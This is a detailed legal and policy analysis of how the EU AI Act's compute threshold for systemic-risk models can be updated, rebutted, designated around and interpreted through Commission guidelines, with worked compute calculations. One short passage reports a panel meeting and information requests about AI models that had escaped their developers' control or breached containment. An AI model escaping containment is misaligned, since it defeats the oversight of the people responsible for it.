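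Under the Treaty, more than half of all members of Parliament, present or not, must vote for an objection, which currently means 361 of 720. In July 2022 some members tried to block a Commission act that labelled certain gas and nuclear investments as sustainable, but they won only 278 of the 353 votes they needed. In the Council, at least 20 of the 27 governments must object, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. France and Germany together have about a third of the population, so they would need only a little more support to stop the Council from objecting to a threshold they liked.

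The table below gives an indicative timetable. Only the objection period has limits in law, and the other durations are rough estimates.

| Stage | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Technical work and drafting | 1 month | 12 months |
| Expert consultation and public comment | 1 month | 3 months |
| Internal approval, translation and adoption | 1 month | 2 months |
| Objection period | 1 month | 6 months |
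| Publication and entry into force | a few days | 1 month |
| Total | about 4 months | about 24 months |

The shortest timetable assumes that the technical work is nearly finished and that Parliament and the Council both confirm after a month that they will not object. If they instead let the three-month objection period run out, the total is about six months. The process could take longer than the longest timetable, because the law does not limit how long the Commission can spend on preparation.

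These delays matter because, at the rate Kumar and Manning assume, the largest training run grows by a factor of 1.6 in four months and about 17 in two years. If the Commission started work on a tenfold increase in the threshold at the end of 2026 and finished two years later, Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies that the new threshold would cover about as many models as the old one did when the work began.

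Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, taking effect the day after the decision is published in the EU's Official Journal. Revocation does not affect delegated acts already in force. If Parliament revoked the power after the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^26, the threshold would stay there until the legislators passed a new law or a court annulled the act. Parliament and the Council therefore have their best chance to influence the threshold during the objection period.

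The Commission's delegated power runs for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on it at least nine months before the term ends, by about the start of November 2028. The power then continues for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension at least three months before the term ends, by about the start of May 2029.

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed many parts of the AI Act in July 2026 but left Articles 51 and 52 alone. It replaced three paragraphs of Article 97 solely to add two delegated powers, one concerning overlaps between the AI Act and product-safety laws and the other concerning the categories used to authorise testing bodies. Those powers run for five years from 27 July 2026, while the power over the threshold keeps its original term. The objection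 period also stayed at three months, extendable by three. For delegated acts under the EU's machinery law, which the same regulation amended, the period is two months, extendable by two.

### What the Commission has done so far

In mid-2025 the Commission appeared to be preparing to update the threshold. The news service MLex reported on 30 July that the Commission would brief member states on its plan at the next meeting of the European AI Board, due on 18 September (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). On the Board, representatives of the national governments advise on how to apply the Act.

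France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi. Experts including machine learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and wanted to add a rebuttal mechanism that would let a provider contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk. The Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its broader plans to simplify EU digital law. It had a practical reason, since it can adopt a delegated act without negotiating each provision with Parliament and the Council.

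Public sources do not make clear what the Commission told the Board in September 2025 or whether the governments discussed a particular number. The Commission's summary of the simplification law it proposed two months later did not mention the threshold.

The Commission returned to the subject in early 2026, in an internal note seen by MLex. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a summary by the legal publisher LexisNexis, lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The first priority was an act on the procedure for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, including fines and companies' procedural rights. The criteria for systemic risk, which probably means Annex XIII, had lower priority, and it was uncertain whether the Commission still meant to adopt the lower-priority measures that year. The Commission could also complete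 its review of the threshold without changing it.

By April 2026 the Commission had still made no commitment on the threshold, although it was based on what models could do in 2023. Bertuzzi described the decision as an early test of whether the Commission could keep the rules current without making them unpredictable. The Commission was probably more cautious because its enforcement powers were due to start in August, and a new threshold in the months before then would have changed which companies had to prepare. Once providers had to answer its questions, the Commission could also expect better figures on training compute than outsiders can produce.

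Parliament and the Council could have changed the 10^25 threshold themselves when they amended the Act in July 2026, but they didn't. This suited the Commission, which wanted to deal with the threshold separately. It doesn't show that Parliament and the Council thought the threshold was right.

In late November 2026, the Commission's online edition of the AI Act, which included amendments up to 27 July, still set the threshold at 10^25. By December, it appears that no delegated act on the threshold was in force and no draft was public, although the Commission may have been working on one. If it adopted an act that month, the new threshold could take effect in March 2027, or sooner if Parliament and the Council both cleared it early.

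### Whether anyone could force a change

The word "shall" suggests that the Commission has a duty to update the threshold. If the Commission neglects such a duty, a member state or another EU institution can formally call on it to act under Article 265 of the Treaty. If the Commission doesn't state its position within two months, the complainant has another two months to go to court. A company or campaign group would find it much harder to bring such a case, because a new threshold would be a general rule, not a decision addressed to it.

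Sweden won a case of this kind in 2015. The EU's law on biocides, such as disinfectants and insect repellents, required the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 13 December 2013 with criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline and argued that it first had to assess the economic impact. In *Sweden v Commission* (T-521/14), the General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, held that the Commission had breached a clear, precise and unconditional obligation.

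Article 51(3) is weaker, because the duty arises only "when necessary" and has no deadline. The European Parliament and Council of the EU imposed a firmer duty in the 2026 amendments, which require the Commission to adopt delegated acts on overlaps with product-safety laws by 2 August 2027. If the Commission misses that date, a government could bring much the same case as Sweden did. Article 51(3) is still stronger than the provision on categories of testing bodies, which only empowers the Commission to adopt delegated acts.

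LexisNexis notes that where a law sets no deadline, the Commission can decide when to adopt such measures. If a government demanded a new threshold, the Commission could reply that it had examined the matter and found no change necessary, which would normally end a case about failure to act. The government could try to challenge the refusal itself, but judges usually defer to the Commission on complex technical assessments unless it has made a manifest error.

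The duty would be strongest if the Commission published a finding that 10^25 no longer reflected the state of the art and then did nothing. Even then, a court could declare that the Commission had failed to act but could not set a new threshold. Sweden had to wait until September 2017, 21 months after it won its case, for the Commission to adopt the criteria for biocides.

### How a new threshold might fail in court

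An opponent of a new threshold could argue that the Commission had changed an essential element of the Act, which only Parliament and the Council may do. The Court of Justice explained this limit in *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10) in 2012. The Council had used an implementing power to adopt rules for patrols at the EU's sea borders, including powers to stop and board ships. The Court annulled the rules because they required political choices that belong to the legislature and allowed serious interference with fundamental rights. It also held that judges must identify essential elements by objective criteria and cannot rely only on the legislature's view.

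A court would probably accept an increase in the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. The number has some features of an essential element, because it largely determines which companies owe costly duties and risk fines for neglecting them. But the legislators expressly allowed the Commission to change it and gave a technical reason for doing so. Recital 111 also calls it an "initial" threshold that the EU should adjust over time. And since the number creates only a presumption, changing it leaves the definition of a systemic-risk model intact.

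It would be less likely to accept an extreme threshold. A threshold of 10^30 FLOP would cover no existing model, so the Commission would effectively have abolished the presumption. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would cover hundreds of models, including many with ordinary abilities. Either change would undermine the legislators' choice to reserve the extra duties for the most capable models.

A dispute over car emissions shows how courts may treat a numerical limit. The Commission allowed diesel cars to exceed the EU's limits on nitrogen oxides by a certain factor in road tests, which in effect relaxed the limits. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, and in 2018 the General Court held that the limits were an essential element which the Commission had no power to change. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in 2022 because the cities were not directly affected and so could not sue. It did not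 decide whether the Commission had been right. The case is only a partial guide, because the legislators had not given the Commission a power over the emissions limits comparable to Article 51(3).

A court could annul new benchmarks for measuring the wrong thing. Dyson challenged a delegated regulation that had manufacturers test vacuum cleaners' energy use with an empty dust bag or container. The General Court annulled the regulation in 2018 because the underlying law required information about energy consumption during use. A provider could make a similar argument if the Commission adopted an indicator of high-impact capabilities that mainly tracked a company's size or revenue.

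Opponents could also challenge the evidence for a new threshold. In 2022 the General Court annulled a delegated regulation that classified some titanium dioxide powders as suspected carcinogens. The Commission had relied on an opinion from the European Chemicals Agency's Risk Assessment Committee, which had used the wrong particle density when judging whether a key study was reliable. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2025. To defend a new threshold, the Commission would need a record of how it estimated training compute and compared the models' abilities. Many public estimates of training compute are uncertain by a factor of three or more.

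Article 51(3) allows the Commission to change the threshold so that it reflects the state of the art, but not solely to relieve European companies. If the Commission raised the threshold to just above the compute used to train a French or German company's best model, with little technical explanation, an opponent could argue that it had used its power for the wrong purpose. The French and German campaign makes a careful technical justification more important, though it does not make an increase unlawful.

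Companies would find it easier to challenge a lower threshold than campaigners would to challenge a higher one. A company that a lower threshold brought under the systemic-risk duties could probably show that the new rule directly affected it, and would have about two months from publication to sue. A consumer group that opposed a higher threshold would have trouble showing direct effect, as the three cities did. Member states, Parliament and the Council can sue without showing that a rule affects them directly, so a serious challenge to a higher threshold would probably have to come from one of them.

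## How the Commission can bring in or release a single model

The Commission can also change its coverage one model at a time, without moving the threshold. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act only presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and the provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Below 10^25, the Commission can still designate a model, which places it in the systemic-risk class. Parliament and the Council have no right to object to these decisions, and a designation can take effect as soon as the Commission notifies the provider.

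### A model above the threshold

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities "or it becomes known that it will be met", according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The notification can therefore be due before the model exists. Training takes considerable planning, and developers allocate computing power in advance, according to the preamble text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. A company that plans a model with 100 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens of data can calculate that training will take about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The two weeks arguably start when the company commits to that plan, perhaps months before training ends. Providers should file through EU SEND, a platform for confidential documents, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page.

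The provider may include in its notification "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof. If it notifies before training, it has no test results for the finished model and can offer only forecasts, for instance from smaller versions. Article 52 does not provide for adding evidence later, although the Commission would have little reason to refuse it.

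A provider that proves its model is far behind the most advanced ones should succeed under Article 52(2). Read literally, the article requires the provider to accept that its model has high-impact capabilities and then show that they create no systemic risk, which would be very hard. But the threshold creates only a presumption of high-impact capabilities, and the Act defines systemic risk as specific to such capabilities. An argument that only a few trusted customers have access is weaker, because the provider could change its customer list at any time.

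The legislators took this procedure almost word for word from the Digital Markets Act of 2022, the EU law on dominant online platforms. Under that law the Commission presumes that a service is an important gateway between businesses and consumers if it has enough users and its owner is large enough. In September 2023 the Commission accepted arguments that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not such gateways, although all three met the numerical thresholds. It rejected similar arguments from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the General Court upheld that decision in *ByteDance v Commission* (T-1077/23) in July 2024. The Digital Markets Act lets the Commission reject arguments that do not "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The AI Act lacks that word, so AI providers may find the presumption slightly easier to rebut.

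If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the model stays in the systemic-risk class. If it accepts them, the provider no longer has to meet the extra duties in Article 55 but must still meet the basic duties of every general-purpose model provider. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision and does not suspend the duties in the meantime, so a cautious provider would comply while it waits.

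The Act gives a provider whose arguments fail no express right to try again later. Article 52(5) lets providers request a reassessment only if the Commission designated their model under Article 52(4). This is a problem for providers of ageing models such as GPT-4, which are far behind the leaders but still above the threshold. They could write to the Commission anyway, or dispute the presumption if the Commission took enforcement action, but the Act has no procedure for removing an old model from the class. Bengio and the other experts who called for a rebuttal mechanism in 2025 presumably wanted something broader or more predictable than Article 52(2).

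The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Article 52(6) sets no date for the first list.

### A model below the threshold

A provider must also notify the Commission of a model below the threshold if suitable tests show that it has high-impact capabilities. Without an agreed test, though, few providers will report that their own model has them. The Commission can therefore designate a model that presents systemic risks if the provider has not reported it. Under Article 52(4), it can also designate models on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office.

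According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can issue an alert only if it has reason to suspect that a model either poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The alert must include the facts, the panel's reasons and a contact at the provider. A majority of the panel's members must vote for it, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a copy of the implementing regulation. With 60 members, that means at least 31 votes.

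After an alert, the Commission may inform the European AI Board and then request documents from the provider and evaluate the model. It does not have to do either, or to designate the model. Article 52(4), which covers designation, refers only to alerts that a model poses a concrete risk, although alerts that a model meets the conditions in Article 51 would fit better. This looks like a drafting error, and it probably matters little because the Commission can use the panel's evidence to designate a model on its own initiative.

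A provider can ask for reassessment from six months after its model's designation, if it gives objective, detailed and new reasons. The Commission must take the request into account but can decline to reassess. If it designated a model on 1 March 2027, the provider could apply from 1 September. If the Commission then confirmed the designation on 1 December, the provider would have to wait until 1 June 2028 to apply again. An obvious new reason would be that competitors had released much stronger models. At the growth rate Kumar and Manning assume, the largest training run doubles in about six months.

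### The criteria in Annex XIII

The Commission must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII when it designates a model under Article 52(4). Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment, so a model does not have to meet all of them.

| Criterion | What the Commission considers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters, which are essentially the weights | Small models keep improving |
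| (b) | Quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens | Quality is much harder to measure than size |
| (c) | Training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use | Better methods need less compute |
| (d) | Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each | The leading models differ from one type to another |
| (e) | Test results, including the range of tasks, ability to learn new ones, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Scores depend on the tools and computation allowed during the test |
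| (f) | Impact on the EU market through reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the Union | Registered users may rarely use the model |
| (g) | Number of registered end-users | The annex gives no number to compare it with |

Criteria (a) to (c) describe what went into a model. This information is easy to obtain, but it has the same weakness as the compute threshold, and a model that needs designation will usually look unremarkable on all three. Criterion (e) is the closest to the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities and should normally carry the most weight. Criterion (d) keeps the Commission from judging a video generator by its mathematical ability. It also directs attention to unusual outputs such as biological sequences, where a model that performs poorly on most tests might still be dangerous.

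Under criterion (f), reaching 10,000 business users creates a presumption only about a model's impact on the market, not about systemic risk as a whole. The threshold probably comes from the Digital Markets Act, which uses the same number but counts active users, and also requires 45 million monthly end-users and a company of a certain financial size. On its own, 10,000 is low, since the EU has more than 30 million businesses. A provider might reach it through a cloud service that offers the model to all its business customers, even if most never try it.

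The Commission can amend Annex XIII by "specifying and updating" the criteria, using the same delegated-act procedure as for the threshold. It could, for example, replace registered users with active ones or name particular tests under criterion (e). Unlike under Article 51(3), the Commission has no duty to use this power. Changing the annex would make some designations easier to justify but would not automatically bring in any model.

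### Whether many users are enough

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines how a regulator could measure reach. It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Reading an article that a model wrote does not count, because otherwise every internet user would be within reach of the major models.

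Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned about bias. A chatbot that slightly favours one side of a political argument may influence each user very little, but the effect could matter to society if millions of people use it. A model doesn't have to be near the frontier to cause this harm. They expect it to be less severe than harm from dangerous capabilities, since reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. They also think this harm is almost certainly happening already.

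They propose that companies that offer a model, including cloud services that host other developers' models, report its users every month. A user would count only after exceeding a minimum number of requests. Companies would report users of their own apps as well as customers who connect to the model through software, because one such customer may run an app with a million users. The enforcement authority would add up the reports for each model. Röttger and colleagues suggest that reach might matter only once a model has millions of users, far above the 10,000 in Annex XIII, although the two figures count different things.

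They reject public data, such as download counts, because it is a poor measure of use. They also reject surveys, because people rarely know which version of a model they are using. They expect their scheme to require reports from hundreds of companies, and leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand those reports.

It is also uncertain whether the Commission could designate a model for its reach alone. Article 51(1)(b) covers models with "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to high-impact capabilities, and recital 111 treats significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to those capabilities. But the Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to high-impact capabilities, and a recital cannot override a definition. Röttger and colleagues think the Commission could legally consider reach, but they propose it as one criterion among several and acknowledge that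 it could dilute the Act's focus on the most capable models. A designation based on user numbers alone would probably be the easiest to challenge in court. User numbers are more useful for choosing between models of similar capability.

### A specialised model just above 10^25

Suppose a company trains the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP model described above to translate, summarise and draft business documents in all the EU's official languages. It would first have to check whether the model is general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) exclude a model that can only transcribe speech, even if it took a lot of compute to train. This model does more than that, so the company should assume it counts as general-purpose.

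The company notifies the Commission and argues that the model poses no systemic risk. Its best evidence would be test results showing that the model is far behind the leading models in programming, science and independent work, and that further training by a customer would not close the gap. It could also submit tests of specific dangers. Another study for the Joint Research Centre, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes combining capability tests with safety tests in areas such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, though many of the safety tests are still in development. If the results are clear, the Commission should accept the argument.

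Now suppose 15,000 European businesses have registered to use the model. Annex XIII presumes that it has a high impact on the market, so the Commission could consider designating it even if its capabilities are modest. The Commission would probably want evidence of an actual problem first, such as translations that consistently distort political news.

A specialised model can still be dangerous. One trained mainly on biology might fail most general tests and still help someone design a pathogen. If it could also perform a wide range of other tasks, the Commission would have good reason to reject the provider's argument. But a model that could only analyse biological sequences would probably not be general-purpose. Articles 51 and 52 cover only general-purpose models, so in that case the Commission could not designate it, however dangerous it was.

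### An efficient model at 3 × 10^24

A second company trains a model with 50 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold. The training data includes many worked answers from a larger model. The finished model reasons at length before it responds, and it matches the leading models on most tests.

The company should therefore notify the Commission itself. If the company disagrees that the tests show high-impact capabilities, the Commission can designate the model. The company would point out that the model has few weights and was trained on a modest amount of data with little compute. The Commission could reply that the test results measure capability more directly than those figures do.

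The Commission would need a defensible way to compare models. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining several test results into one score. The tests are weighted by principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores on which the models differ most. The enforcement authority then picks a reference model, whose score serves as the threshold. If the reference model scored 70 and the efficient model scored 72, the Commission would have a clear basis for designation.

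This still leaves some choices open to dispute. The efficient model might score 72 with ten minutes of reasoning per question and 55 with ten seconds, so the Commission would have to set the test conditions in advance. A company might also deliberately make its model score badly. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest safeguards against this and propose updating the method every six months with advice from a group of experts.

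If the model is open-weight, the AI Office can download it and run the tests without the company's help. The Office may know less about how the company trained the model, because providers of open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties. Designation would put the model in the systemic-risk class and end that exemption, but the company still could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

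### What had happened by December 2026

*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts until its full enforcement powers began in August 2026. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so for ten of the twelve months that the alerts were supposed to cover, there was no panel to issue them.

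The panel's 60 members serve renewable two-year terms, and most work in academia, according to the European Commission. They include Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn, one of the researchers who proposed a combined test score. The panel is therefore well qualified to identify a model like the efficient one above. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting about models that had escaped their developers' control. It then contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment.

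At the regular meeting on 23 November, the AI Office briefed the panel on its first enforcement actions, and the members discussed their future work on evaluations and several kinds of risk. The Commission's account of the meeting mentions no qualified alert or designation. By December, no designation, decision on a provider's rebuttal or list of systemic-risk models appears to have been public.

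This doesn't prove that nobody had tried to rebut the presumption, because providers file their arguments confidentially. The Commission may have had little need to designate models so far, because its most urgent questions concerned companies whose leading models are almost certainly above 10^25 FLOP already. It had also confirmed sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The replies could reveal efficient models that it had overlooked.

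### How many models the Commission could handle this way

EU law requires the Commission to give reasons for each decision and to hear the provider before deciding against it. The provider then has about two months to challenge the decision in the General Court. A challenge does not suspend the provider's duties unless the court orders a suspension. ByteDance got a judgment in eight months because the court used a fast-track procedure. Zalando, an online clothes retailer, challenged its designation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and lost in September 2025 after about 26 months. A provider would rarely go to court to release one model that will soon be out of date, but it might do so to establish a rule for its later models.

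The procedure suits a handful of efficient models a year. Its main weakness is speed, since AI companies often replace a model within months. If the Commission takes six months to test a model, hear the provider and write a decision, the company may already be selling a successor, which may need a new decision. Much of the first analysis would still be useful, and a published decision would show other companies what evidence counts.

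Releasing models one by one would be much more work. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 48 new models will cross 10^25 FLOP in 2028. If providers contested three-quarters of them and each case took half a year of one official's time, the Commission would need 18 officials for this task alone. So many releases would also be hard to reconcile with the word "exceptionally" in Article 52(2). If most models above 10^25 FLOP turned out to pose no systemic risk, that would be strong evidence that the threshold no longer reflected the state of the art, and Article 51(3) would then require the Commission to change it.

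## How Commission guidelines move the boundary

The AI Act leaves several key terms open, so the European Commission can change which companies have duties by explaining how it interprets those terms. Article 96 requires it to issue guidelines on implementing the Act. The Commission published its guidelines on general-purpose models on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. They contain two numerical tests that are not in the Act, a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for being a general-purpose model and a one-third rule for companies that modify somebody else's model. The guidelines also list which operations count towards the 10^25 threshold, so the Commission can move a model across that threshold by changing the list, without changing the number.

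### The test for a general-purpose model

The Act defines a general-purpose model by the wide range of tasks it can competently perform, but gives no way to measure that range. The European Commission decided that it could not draw up a precise list of tasks, so it normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate text (including computer code) or speech, or generate images or video from a text prompt.

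The 10^23 FLOP figure is based on recital 98, which suggests treating models with at least a billion weights and a large amount of training data as general. To convert this into compute, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight widely used models with very roughly a billion weights each, and got results from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. One language model with 600 million weights was above 10^23 because its developer had trained it on 36 trillion tokens, while another with 3.8 billion weights was below because it had been trained on only 3.3 trillion.

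The type of output matters because a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission considers image and video generators narrower, but still flexible enough to include. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to play chess or forecast the weather fails this part of the test.

Other narrow models pass both parts and still fall outside the rules. The Commission's examples include models that can only read text aloud, sharpen images, repair damaged pictures or compose songs. Conversely, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of tasks well. This exception should become more important as training methods improve.

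### The lower figure in the draft

The Commission's April 2025 consultation draft set the figure at 10^22 FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. Companies could rebut the presumption by showing that a model was too narrow, as De Boel, Mithal and colleagues explain in *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*.

The European Commission explained the tenfold increase in a footnote. Several of the draft's reference models were trained with less than 10^23 FLOP, but universities and non-profit groups had built them purely for research, so the Commission concluded that they did not represent the models the Act should cover.

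The change removed the presumption that language, image and video models trained with between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP are general-purpose. For example, a university group that trains a model with 1.1 billion weights on 3 trillion tokens uses about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, so the presumption would have covered its model under the draft but does not under the final text. The same is true of the model with 3.8 billion weights, which the Commission describes as widely used, so the change did not benefit only academics.

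Even the higher figure covers hundreds of models, although some may be too narrow or unavailable in Europe. Most of their providers have only the basic duties, so this test affects far more companies than the 10^25 threshold but places a much smaller burden on each.

### Which operations count

The European Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it counts only the operations that directly contribute to updating the weights. To decide whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, it uses a broader cumulative total, which generally includes all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities.

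| Activity | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges or reuses | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the larger "parent" model used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers | No |
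| Testing the model, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave | No |
| Research that helps only through what people learn from it | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The Commission's lists have no separate item for reinforcement learning. The operations that update the weights clearly count. The model's attempts at each problem are in effect synthetic data that nobody else can access, so the operations that produce them should count too, even when the attempts fail. Generating attempts can take far more compute than updating the weights, as it did for AlphaGo Zero. It is less clear whether a developer must count the operations a reward model uses to score the attempts, because the exclusion for reward models covers only their training.

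The distillation rule favours small models trained on the answers of much larger ones. Their developers must count the compute used to generate those answers, unless the answers are public, but not the compute used to train the larger model. Counting that training compute would be hard to justify, because the small model usually gains only part of the larger model's ability. But the exclusion means the Commission can cover very capable distilled models below the compute threshold only by designating them individually.

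Erben and colleagues had recommended a similar method, which counts all compute that directly contributes to updating the weights and then allows specific exclusions. They warned that the term "cumulative" needed clarification. They also wrote that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier, which is a good reason to put the counting rules in guidelines, because the Commission can revise those more easily than the Act.

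A developer must also know whether an updated version counts as a new model. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as part of the same model. A company that releases five updated versions therefore documents and assesses them as one model. But the compute used for updates is added to the model's total, so a model that starts below 10^25 FLOP can cross the threshold after its release. Recital 111 refers to work done "prior to deployment", so a provider might object to counting later updates. The Commission could answer that the provider finishes each update before deploying the updated version.

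### Two ways to estimate the total

A provider can estimate its compute from the hardware or from the model's design. The hardware-based formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the duration in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second and U is the average share of that speed the chips actually achieve. For 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, running for 60 days at 40% utilisation, this gives

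4,000 × 5.184 × 10^6 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

The result depends heavily on utilisation. At 50%, which the European Commission assumes in its examples, the same chips would perform about 1.03 × 10^25 operations in that time and the model would cross the threshold.

The parameter-based formula is the rule of thumb from BIS's worked example, written with P for the number of weights and D for the number of training tokens:

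C ≈ 6 × P × D

For a model with 80 billion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the hardware-based result. The formula is meant for "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token, but many newer models use only a fraction of theirs. If a model uses a tenth of its weights for each token, putting its total number of weights into the formula would overstate its compute about tenfold.

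The Commission accepts either method, or another one, if the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. The provider must document its assumptions. It must also count all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, so using faster, less precise arithmetic does not lower the total.

### A model on either side of the threshold

Suppose the company with the 80-billion-weight model wants to improve that model's reasoning. It uses another of its models, with 200 billion weights, to write 5 trillion tokens of worked answers. It keeps the best tenth of the answers and trains the smaller model on them. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on one takes about six.

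| Activity | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 8 × 10^10 × 1.7 × 10^13 | 8.16 × 10^24 |
| Training on the answers it keeps | 6 × 8 × 10^10 × 5 × 10^11 | 0.24 × 10^24 |
| Generating all the answers | 2 × 2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 | 2.00 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 1.04 × 10^25 |

The company has to notify the Commission because the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The model is in the systemic-risk class only because the company must count the compute used to generate answers it threw away. Without that compute, the total would be 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If only the operations that update the weights counted, it would be 8.4 × 10^24.

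Under a literal reading of the guidelines, the company could avoid this by publishing the answers, because generating publicly accessible data does not count. But the European Commission made that exception because developers may be unable to tell synthetic data from other public data. This company knows where its data came from, so the Commission might refuse to apply the exception.

The 30% margin matters even more in this example, because a company that honestly estimated 8 × 10^24 FLOP would be within the margin if the true figure were 1.04 × 10^25. The company must still give its best estimate, not the lowest number it can defend. But for models within about 30% of the threshold, the Commission will often have to examine the calculation to tell whether they exceed it.

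### Who counts as a provider

The European Commission also interprets "placing on the market" to include using a model internally, if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A bank that trains a general-purpose model and uses it only to decide on loans in the EU could therefore be a provider. A developer outside the EU can also become a provider if a customer builds its model into a product for the EU market. To avoid this, the developer must clearly rule out use in the EU. If the customer still builds the model into a product for that market, the customer becomes the provider.

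The guidelines matter most when one company modifies another's model. Fine-tuning is common and often cheap, so treating every modified version as a new model could create thousands of providers. Under the one-third rule, the Commission normally treats the modifying company as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The threshold is 2 × 10^23 FLOP for an original model trained with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and 7 × 10^24 FLOP for GPT-4, based on Epoch AI's estimate that its training used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

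The draft rule was much stricter. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, a company would have become a provider if its modification used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the draft's general-purpose threshold. A company modifying a model trained with 6 × 10^23 FLOP can now use about 60 times as much compute before a provider's duties apply. For models with systemic risk, a company would have taken on the extra duties at a third of 10^25 FLOP under the draft, according to Pinsent Masons, another law firm. The final limit for these models rises with the compute used to train the original model.

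The European Commission says it uses a proportion because a fixed limit would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. Training on a given amount of extra data takes more operations in a larger model.

If the modifying company does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the limit is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other model. Secrecy about the largest models' compute can therefore bring more providers under the rules. Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's compute at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put the limit for modifying it at about 1.7 × 10^26. For a company that could not estimate Grok 4's compute, the limit would be about 50 times lower.

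A company that exceeds the limit for an ordinary model only has to document its changes, explain what new data it used and apply a copyright policy to that data. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified version is one too, and the company must meet all the extra duties. If 10 companies each made such a modification to the same open-weight model, the Commission would have 11 providers to supervise instead of one.

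Modifications that meet the test are probably rare so far. In its *General FAQ* on the guidelines, the European Commission describes the limit as high and says it will exempt the vast majority of developers. If a separate company had done all the later training that made DeepSeek-R1 a reasoning model, it would have used about 20% of the original model's training compute, well below the limit of a third. The Commission accepts that few modifications may meet the test now, but expects more to do so as companies use more compute to modify models.

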